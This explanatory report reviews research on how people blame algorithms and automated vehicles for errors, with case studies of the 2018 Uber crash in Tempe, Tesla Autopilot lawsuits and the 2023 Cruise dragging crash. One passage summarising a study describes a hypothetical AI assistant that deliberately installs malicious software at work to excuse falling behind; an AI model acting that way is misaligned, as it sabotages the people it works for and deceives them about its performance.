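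This could make people too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The Waymo carrying Slotkin failed at something most learner drivers could manage when it sat behind a dumpster through a green light, but that is little evidence of how often Waymos injure people. Microsoft's software succeeded at diagnoses that most doctors find very hard, and readers could wrongly conclude that it must be reliable at routine ones.

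Doubts about an algorithm can also discourage people from seeking help. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most disability benefit calculations wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), whether they would apply for these benefits if they needed them and their own state used an algorithm (or a person). The average was 3.15 for an algorithm and 2.63 for a person. In a similar study of 201 parents and expectant parents, which asked about aid for poor families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. Here too, some of the reluctance may have existed before anyone read about a mistake.

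### Less anger when an algorithm discriminates

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based the scenarios in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* on a recruiting algorithm that Amazon developed and later scrapped. The algorithm marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In most of the eight studies, participants read that a fictional company, AeonTech, hired almost no women as software engineers because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men.

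In the main test, with 770 people, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 73 when a person was, a *d* of 0.42. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, with an average rating of 59, compared with 75 for the person. Once the researchers accounted for perceived motive, the difference in outrage disappeared.

Bigman and colleagues had first run this test with 240 people and found a difference in outrage that could have been chance, so they recruited more. Adding people after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. But they found the same pattern in five further experiments. The effect ranged from a *d* of 0.80 in the smallest, with 122 people, to 0.26 in the largest, with 1,503 people in the UK. The largest experiment probably gives the best estimate of the true size. In that experiment, the difference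 was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group that suffered the discrimination.

To test whether motive causes the difference, Bigman and colleagues varied who had written the software. They asked 783 people to imagine the discrimination had happened at Amazon and to rate their outrage from 1 to 7:

| Who or what discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human resources specialist | 5.85 |
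| An algorithm from a company known for being hostile to women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no information about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women, with equal pay | 4.96 |

A reporter who describes a system's makers may therefore change how angry readers are about the same harm. This could hold a careless company to account, but it could also protect one with a good reputation.

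Outrage does not depend only on perceived motive. In another experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions, raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, which would cancel out the effect of the added perceived prejudice.

People also give machines less credit. When a company's ratings of applicants led it to hire unusually many women, participants' positive opinion of the company averaged 51 out of 100 if a person had done the rating and 42 if an algorithm had. This fits the explanation based on motive, since an algorithm cannot want to treat women fairly.

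### Does the company get away with it?

People can be less angered by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible and still end up just as angry at the company. In one study, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech before and after participants learned that it had discriminated against applicants. Average outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company screened applicants with an algorithm, and from 11 to 60 when it used a person. The smaller increase for the algorithm (41 points compared with 49) is evidence of an outrage deficit. But the company that used an algorithm still ended up with at least as much outrage, because many people had disliked its use of an algorithm even before they learned of the discrimination.

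A study of 155 Norwegian technology workers also suggests that weaker outrage may have few consequences. Their outrage was high in both cases, averaging 6.16 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.60 for a person. They were about equally likely either way to want an apology, an internal audit and an effort to hire more women, though a study this small could miss modest differences.

Evidence about legal liability more strongly supports the worry that companies escape blame. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether AeonTech was liable in a lawsuit over intentional discrimination. Agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had. However, such a lawsuit requires proof of discriminatory intent, so anyone who doubted that software could be prejudiced had a legal reason to side with the company. The result may not apply to a claim that doesn't depend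 on intent, such as an appeal against a miscalculated benefit.

People can also blame a machine's developer and user rather than the machine itself. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more but did not blame the system more.

People sometimes blame the machine itself, even though it cannot pay compensation. In a small experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants blamed an AI system more than the person using it, though the two had done different things. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where such blame goes when a court can't assign it to software. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm,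 such as the loss of a company's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the blame again.

One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. On the second try, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. Under a common rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would now get $75,000. If the company had taken on the AI's 15% instead, the victim would get $90,000.

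How often this happens depends on how it is measured. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame. But some of those jurors had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The company's share fell short of this proportional increase in 27% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not include cases in which a human employee made the same mistake, so their results can't show whether victims do worse when a machine is involved.

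### High expectations and low control

People may judge a machine's failure harshly because they expected it to be perfect, or gently because they think the people who built and use it are really in control. *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2023) tested both ideas.

In one experiment, 541 Americans either read about a patient who died after brain surgery or imagined losing a lawsuit over their stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI robot. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), the average fairness rating was 2.72 for humans and 2.28 for AI, a *d* of about 0.36. Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently, which accounted for 0.10 points of the 0.44-point gap. They also thought it had less control over the outcome, which narrowed the gap by 0.03 points.

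Both effects are in the direction Jones-Jang and Park predicted, but together they leave 0.37 points of the gap unexplained. Participants may simply have objected to a robot deciding a lawsuit or performing brain surgery. The comparison was also uneven, because the human surgeon was a Harvard-trained veteran and the AI had no credentials.

In the second experiment, 599 people imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job after experts had given them either a 50% or a 97% chance of success. Participants judged human and AI decisions about equally fair when the chance was 50%, but judged the AI's decision more harshly when it was 97%. Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people penalize AI more than humans for disappointing high expectations. But the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's accuracy. Participants may have assumed that a human interviewer who rejected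 a strong candidate had noticed something the experts missed, but not assumed the same of the AI.

Both experiments measured fairness, which isn't the same as blame. A patient's family could think a death was unfair without blaming the surgeon, whether human or robot.

### Errors in public services

Coloumbe's *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey experiment with 8,000 Canadians that comes closer to measuring tolerance for harm. Participants evaluated public services after errors by either AI or public servants. Some errors were false positives, such as paying a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it, and others were false negatives, such as refusing someone who is. Participants reacted strongly against errors by AI but did not seem to care which type they were. This is surprising, since being wrongly refused a benefit usually hurts a family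 far more than one mistaken payment hurts taxpayers.

The published summary gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much less error people would accept from AI. Some of the reaction may also reflect a general dislike of government AI. Coloumbe found attitudes to its use ranging from mild indifference to broad opposition. Policy Options reports a more favourable survey of 2,000 Canadians, in which 42% supported using AI to clear bottlenecks in public services and 32% opposed it.

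People can object to AI in government before it makes any mistake. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions explained how officials do the work now. Others explained how AI could do it and the benefits of using it. The rest described the benefits and one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

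Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding any one of the risks raised that sense to about 5.4 and reduced trust below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

Human officials can also be secretive and hard to challenge, but Wuttke and colleagues did not give any participants a description that stressed this, so their experiment can't show that people hold AI to a higher standard. It does suggest that people care about being able to challenge a decision, which a news story about error rates alone would not cover.

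### Competence and morality

Transference and the outrage deficit may both hold because the same reader can judge a machine harshly for incompetence but blame it less than a human for a moral wrong. A benefits algorithm that miscalculates payments seems incompetent, and readers expect similar algorithms to be no better. A hiring algorithm that rates women lower seems less bigoted than a recruiter who does the same, so it makes people less angry.

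*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that moral judgments spread from one machine to others, as doubts about competence do, which counts against this explanation. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that either did its job normally or deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad behaviour raised expectations of immoral behaviour from chatbot assistants in general by 1.19 points on a 1-to-7 scale, and from human assistants in general by 0.82 points. The difference between the two increases could be chance (p = 0.07).

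In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general. This time, one AI's bad behaviour made participants think worse of all AIs, but one human's did not make them think worse of all humans. Even so, they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human.

The explanation can be checked against each outcome:

| Outcome | Who or what did worse | Fits the explanation? |
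|---|---|---|
| Expected failure by others (Longoni and colleagues) | Algorithm | Yes |
| Willingness to apply for benefits (Longoni and colleagues) | Algorithm | Yes |
| Outrage at discrimination (Bigman and colleagues) | Person | Yes |
| Praise for hiring more women (Bigman and colleagues) | Algorithm | Yes |
| Liability for intentional discrimination (Bigman and colleagues) | Person | Yes |
| Outrage at the company after discrimination (Bigman and colleagues) | No clear difference | No |
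| Fairness of a bad outcome (Jones-Jang and Park) | AI | No |
| Moral view of the whole group (Manoli and colleagues) | AI in one experiment, no clear difference in the other | No |
| Reaction to errors in public services (Coloumbe) | AI | Unclear |

Perceived motive explains more of these results than a general tendency to excuse machines from moral blame does. People suspect prejudice when a recruiter rates women lower, and they suspect less of it when an algorithm does the same. Few people suspect a bad motive when a surgeon loses a patient, so a robot surgeon isn't judged less harshly for lacking one. This would explain why participants were less outraged by the hiring algorithm than by a human recruiter, but thought the robot surgeon less fair than a human surgeon.

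Studies disagree about crashes, so neither explanation fits them well. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people found harm to pedestrians more acceptable when an automated vehicle caused it.

### What a decisive study would measure

The two main sets of experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Longoni and colleagues studied mistakes in public benefits and asked participants whether another algorithm would fail, while Bigman and colleagues studied discrimination in hiring and asked participants how angry they were. A better study would ask the same people both questions about the same events.

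Suppose participants read about a benefits office that wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 eligible applicants. For some the decisions come from an algorithm, and for others from a team of clerks. In one version of the story the cause is a miscalculation, and in the other it is lower scores for people with foreign names. Two more groups read how the office works, with either an algorithm or clerks, but nothing about errors. Everyone then answers the same questions:

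- How many of 1,000 eligible applicants would a similar office in another state wrongly refuse?
- How angry are you about the way this office makes decisions?
- How many wrongful refusals per 1,000 would you accept before wanting the office to change who or what decides?
- Who, if anyone, should have to explain wrongful refusals and compensate the applicants?

The study would need more people than most of the studies described here. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 between two groups takes about 394 people per group. The researchers would also need to test whether the gap between algorithm and clerks is larger for discrimination than for miscalculation. Detecting a difference of that size between two gaps takes about twice as many people per group, or roughly 4,700 across all six groups.

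If the algorithm provoked less anger than the clerks only when the cause was discrimination, motive would be the better explanation. If it provoked less anger in both versions, people would seem to excuse machines morally in general. Comparing the other groups with those that read nothing about errors would show whether the story had any effect. For example, if the groups that read nothing expected 60 wrongful refusals from another state's algorithm and 50 from its clerks, and the other groups gave the same answers, the news of a failure would not have widened the gap.

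The last two questions would show what the public's judgment means for the people harmed. Participants might accept 30 wrongful refusals from clerks and only 10 from an algorithm, but be less likely to say that anyone should compensate the applicants the algorithm wrongly refused. In that case, news of an algorithm's failure could turn the public against the system without helping the people it harmed.

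## Who is blamed when a driver and an automated car both fail

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down. In most experiments on error, people judge either a machine or a person, but in Tempe both had failed, and so had the company that put them on the road. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, but Uber was never criminally charged.

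### Six seconds in Tempe

The most complete account of the crash is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
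|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other" and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
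| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane.

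Uber's engineers built in the one-second wait before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to handle emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the wait began. If a collision was unavoidable after the wait, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because both companies thought the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking on, the simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

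### From the victim to the driver

Herzberg was blamed first. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been hard for a human or a computer to avoid hitting her, because she "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, repeated this in Fortune, along with Vasquez's account that it was "like a flash". He added that Herzberg was about 100 yards from a crosswalk and may have been homeless. The crosswalk was relevant, but homelessness had no bearing on whether the car could have stopped.

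Moir soon went further and told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable". News outlets around the world repeated her conclusion, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, although her department had barely begun to investigate. Herzberg was dead, and nobody had yet checked Vasquez's account. The surviving driver is often the only witness police speak to after ordinary crashes too, as Streetsblog USA (2019) points out.

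A few days later the police released footage from the car. The interior camera had filmed Vasquez looking away from the road, which Streetsblog USA's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) treated as a rebuttal of the police account. But in the footage of the road, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which still made her seem almost impossible to avoid. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility much better than the footage suggested.

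That difference determines whether an alert driver could have stopped. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 97 feet before braking. At the braking rate police calculated for that car and road, the car needs about 70 more feet to stop, or about 170 in total.

- In the footage, Herzberg appears when the car is about 125 feet away, which is too late to stop.
- In reality, Vasquez had a clear line of sight to her from 350 feet, about twice the distance needed.

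In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally see someone, but 637 feet leaves a large margin for error.

Attention then turned to Vasquez and her past. Splinter's *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* (2018) criticised The Wall Street Journal for building a story around her criminal record, which included a conviction for attempted armed robbery in 2000. The record doesn't show whether she was watching the road, though it might raise questions about how Uber vetted its staff. The news report on her guilty plea five years later still mentioned the record in its last paragraph.

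In June 2018 Tempe's investigators concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and sought a manslaughter charge against Vasquez. Moir told Phoenix New Times that the Chronicle had taken her remarks out of context, but agreed she had used the word "unavoidable".

Within three months, official blame had moved from the dead woman to the driver. A full public account of Uber's part took 20 months. Vasquez's own account took four years, until she first spoke to a journalist for a Wired feature by Lauren Smiley in March 2022. Uber declined to talk to Smiley, who pieced together its side from records and from current and former employees, as she explains in Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*. By 2022, probably few of the people who had read that the crash was unavoidable were still following the story.

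### One conviction

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard.

They also listed contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed in front of an approaching car, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Arizona had done too little to oversee the tests. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and not guarded against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the camera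 recordings that could have revealed her habits.

A reporter could accurately write either "Distracted driver caused fatal Uber crash" or "Uber's poor safety culture contributed to fatal crash". These are emphasis frames, each stressing a different failure. The NTSB's wording is closer to the first, because the agency calls the driver's failure the cause and the others contributing factors. The agency says it does not assign blame, but few newspaper readers would know that.

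Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai county attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her one-page letter, written eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, does not explain why. In it, she warns that the video probably misrepresents what happened and recommends that an expert determine what the driver should have been able to see.

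After the case went back to Maricopa County, prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before then, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

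The plea also left a factual dispute unsettled. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no activity.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", an operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

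Vasquez fits this description only in part. She received the criminal punishment for a death that Uber's decisions had helped to cause. But she had a steering wheel, a brake and, according to the NTSB's evidence, enough time to use them. The description would fit better if she had been watching the tablet because Uber told her to, and had relied on the car to warn her. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 12 feet in that time.

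One conviction also can't show whether people in general blame the human too much. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested this with stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup that could overrule it, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would have missed. In others, both made a mistake, with the main driver staying on course towards the pedestrian and the backup failing to step in.

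Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The researchers combined the two ratings, and for machine drivers they also combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, the researchers' model estimated blame at about 82 out of 100 for a machine that swerved into the pedestrian and 86 for a human who did so, a difference that could be chance. A human who had done nothing wrong got only about 20, so people were not blaming the human regardless of fault.

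The results changed when both had made a mistake. The second study gives these averages:

| Who was driving | Blame for the human | Blame for the car and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, with a human backup (like Tesla's Autopilot) | 70 | 60 |
| Human, with a machine backup (like Toyota's planned "Guardian Angel") | 73 | 49 |
| Machine alone | | 76 |

When a human and an automated car both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, regardless of which was the main driver. They had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. The gap did not appear in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

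Awad and colleagues emphasise that machines get less blame when they share control with a human. In the first study, a machine that was driving got a blame rating of 68 if its backup was another machine and 57 if its backup was a person, although it had done the same thing in both cases. That drop may be reasonable, because when both drivers are machines, the manufacturer has made two mistakes instead of one. The 10-point gap between human and machine in the Autopilot-like car is better evidence for Elish's idea, because the human and the machine had each made one mistake.

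These results may also explain why studies of crashes seem to disagree. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, but each was driving alone. People may blame a machine more than a human when it drives alone, and less when it shares the driving with a human they can blame instead.

Awad and colleagues did not vary how hard it was for the human to step in, and that difficulty is central to the moral crumple zone. In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues studied it by asking participants about crashes in which a partly automated car suddenly needed its driver to take over. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver, which is closer to what Elish describes.

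Even people who might be blamed themselves can hold the humans on board most responsible. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances that drive themselves, with nobody needing to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 said the crew on board would be most responsible, 8 chose the system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the fire department. One respondent would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible. The sample is tiny and comes from one station, and firefighters may have an unusually strong sense of duty.

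### What the wording of a crash report can change

Crash reports usually give readers only a few sentences and rarely set out who made which mistake. They may leave out the driver, as Ralph and colleagues found in local coverage of ordinary crashes. *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, a summary on the science news site Phys.org, links such coverage to the lack of public pressure for safer roads in the United States.

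In 2019, Tara Goddard, Ralph and colleagues tested whether the wording of a crash report changes whom readers blame. They gave about 1,000 people one of three accounts of a driver hitting a pedestrian. The first focused on the pedestrian and the second on the driver. The third focused on the driver but also described other crashes and the design of the road. Readers blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less when the account focused on the driver. Readers of the third account put more blame on other factors, such as the road, and were more supportive of improving it for pedestrians.

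This is some of the most direct evidence that wording changes whom readers hold responsible, and it fits Iyengar's argument about episodic news better than the Dutch study of the economic crisis did. But the third version also gave readers extra facts, not just different wording.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the experiment with automated cars. The Tempe crash would provide good material, because at least three true accounts were possible:

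- A woman with drugs in her blood crossed a dark road away from a crosswalk.
- A driver was streaming a television show when her car hit a pedestrian.
- A company tested a car that would hold off braking for a second in an emergency.

All three could be the same length and come from the same official report. If Goddard and colleagues' result carries over, readers of the first would blame Herzberg more, and readers of the second would blame Vasquez more. The effect of the third is harder to predict. Hou and colleagues found that making companies the actors in a sentence did not change how responsible readers held developers, but their edits did not reveal that a company had done anything wrong.

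### Tesla's drivers

Reporters also focused on the driver after the first fatal Autopilot crash, in Florida in May 2016. Tesla's statement was almost even-handed: "Neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the tractor-trailer". But according to Awad and colleagues, press attention was heavily skewed towards blaming the driver. This is their impression of the coverage, as they did not count articles. A rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film spread quickly but later proved to have no evidence behind it.

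Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, used the same crash as a case study in how society learns about new technology. He argued that words like "self-driving" and "autonomous" are misleading because people decide what these cars are for and how the cars learn. Drivers who believe those words may stop watching the road, and news readers may overlook the engineers' role.

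In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

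The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer, so more than four-fifths of the $243 million in the headlines was punishment. Someone who saw only that figure could easily think the jury had blamed Tesla for most of the crash, when it had put two-thirds of the fault on McGee.

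In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that because the jury held the driver primarily responsible, there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla. This doesn't follow from the percentages alone, since a company could be responsible for a third of a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The two sides dispute whether Tesla's conduct was that bad.

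The verdict is not yet final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla in July, listed the case as pending. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

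Sometimes the driver is the main cause. In July 2026, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### Jurors and news readers

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would go too easy on companies, because jurors would blame the human whenever both had failed. They therefore preferred federal safety rules to lawsuits. The Key Largo jury did blame the human more than Tesla. Converting the ratings for the Autopilot-like car in Awad's experiment into shares gives the car and its maker about 46% of the blame, more than the jury gave Tesla. But the comparison is rough, because the driver in the experiment had only failed to step in, while McGee was looking for his phone at 62 mph. And Tesla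 still faces a large penalty, $243 million, if the award survives.

Jurors had information that a typical crash report leaves out. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told them that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Electrek (2026) reported that they also heard about Elon Musk's public claims for the system, and that Tesla argued this was unfair. Tesla's lawyers could answer all of this in court. Unlike newspaper readers, who can forget about the company's share of the fault, the jurors then had to put a number on it.

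Federal law bars lawyers from using an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. If Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial, the jury could not have read the report that explains most clearly what Uber did wrong, even though it is available online.

One verdict can't show that jurors generally judge companies differently from news readers, especially since most lawsuits settle before reaching a jury. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case. Nobody seems to have asked people who only read about the Key Largo crash how they would divide the fault, and no jury considered the Tempe crash.

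Researchers could still use Tempe to make the comparison. One group would read the first two days of news coverage, a second would read a summary of the evidence with arguments for Vasquez and for Uber, and a third would read the coverage and then, a week later, the summary. Everyone would divide 100 points of fault among Herzberg, Vasquez, Uber and Arizona. Suppose the first group gave Uber 15 points and the second gave it 45. If the third group also gave it 45, the summary would have undone the effect of the early coverage. If the third group gave it 30, half of the effect would have remained, and a correction published 20 months later would probably undo even less of it.

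## The Cruise crash of 2023: the press, the company and the regulators

The first accounts of the San Francisco crash put all the blame on the self-driving car, whereas the first public account of the Tempe crash, five and a half years earlier, had cleared the car involved. Cruise was so intent on correcting the San Francisco accounts that it left out the worst thing its car had done, which was to drag the pedestrian after hitting her.

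On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Over the next day, Cruise told reporters and officials about the Nissan but did not volunteer that the robotaxi had dragged her.

The most detailed account of that day comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired on 25 October, the day after California suspended its driverless permits. The firm represented Cruise and its parent company, General Motors. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview any regulators. Cruise published the report the following January (Cruise, 2024). The internal messages in it are better evidence than the interviews, because staff wrote many of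 them before anyone had accused Cruise of hiding something.

### The crash

The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, and its driver fled.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the robotaxi's part in the crash from data that Exponent, an engineering firm also working for Cruise, had analysed. The robotaxi hit the woman at about 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and a front wheel ran over her. Its software misclassified this as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good when its software detected a problem with the wheels, and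 might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. In its statement on the law firm's report, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Koopman disagrees, arguing from Exponent's data that the car could have missed her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. At 18.4 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.8 seconds. A human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have hit her before touching the brake, so a person probably could not have avoided the impact, though a computer perhaps could have. Exponent was more favourable to Cruise, concluding in its summary that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

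Koopman also points out that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. "A human driver caused this crash" was a fair summary of how the crash began, but it left out much of what the robotaxi did even before it dragged her.

### A false story and an incomplete correction

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. The fire department had encouraged this mistake by saying that a woman was "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle" without mentioning the other car. Cruise later counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, more than for any previous incident. The company was hoping to expand in San Francisco at the time. One executive wrote "We are drowning" to another, who complained that Cruise was afraid to release "an exonerating video".

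Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had 14 seconds of footage that clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman. Staff made a slower, 21-second version, which they showed to reporters by sharing their screens. It ended at about the moment the robotaxi reached her. Soon after midnight, press staff also drafted a line for reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", though the stop had lasted less than a tenth of a second.

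The press staff did not yet know about the dragging, but a contractor at the scene had found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped. Remote staff in Arizona had watched the car pulling over, and Koopman thinks they knew of the dragging almost immediately. Cruise did not interview them until 10 October.

The news reached the company's leaders over the next few hours:

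- **2:14 a.m.** The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, becomes available, but no one at Cruise gets a notification.
- **3:45 a.m.** Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posts in an emergency chat channel with 77 members that the car seems to have moved with the woman underneath.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people join a crisis meeting at which staff discuss the dragging.
- **6:28 a.m.** A link to the full video appears in the chat channel.
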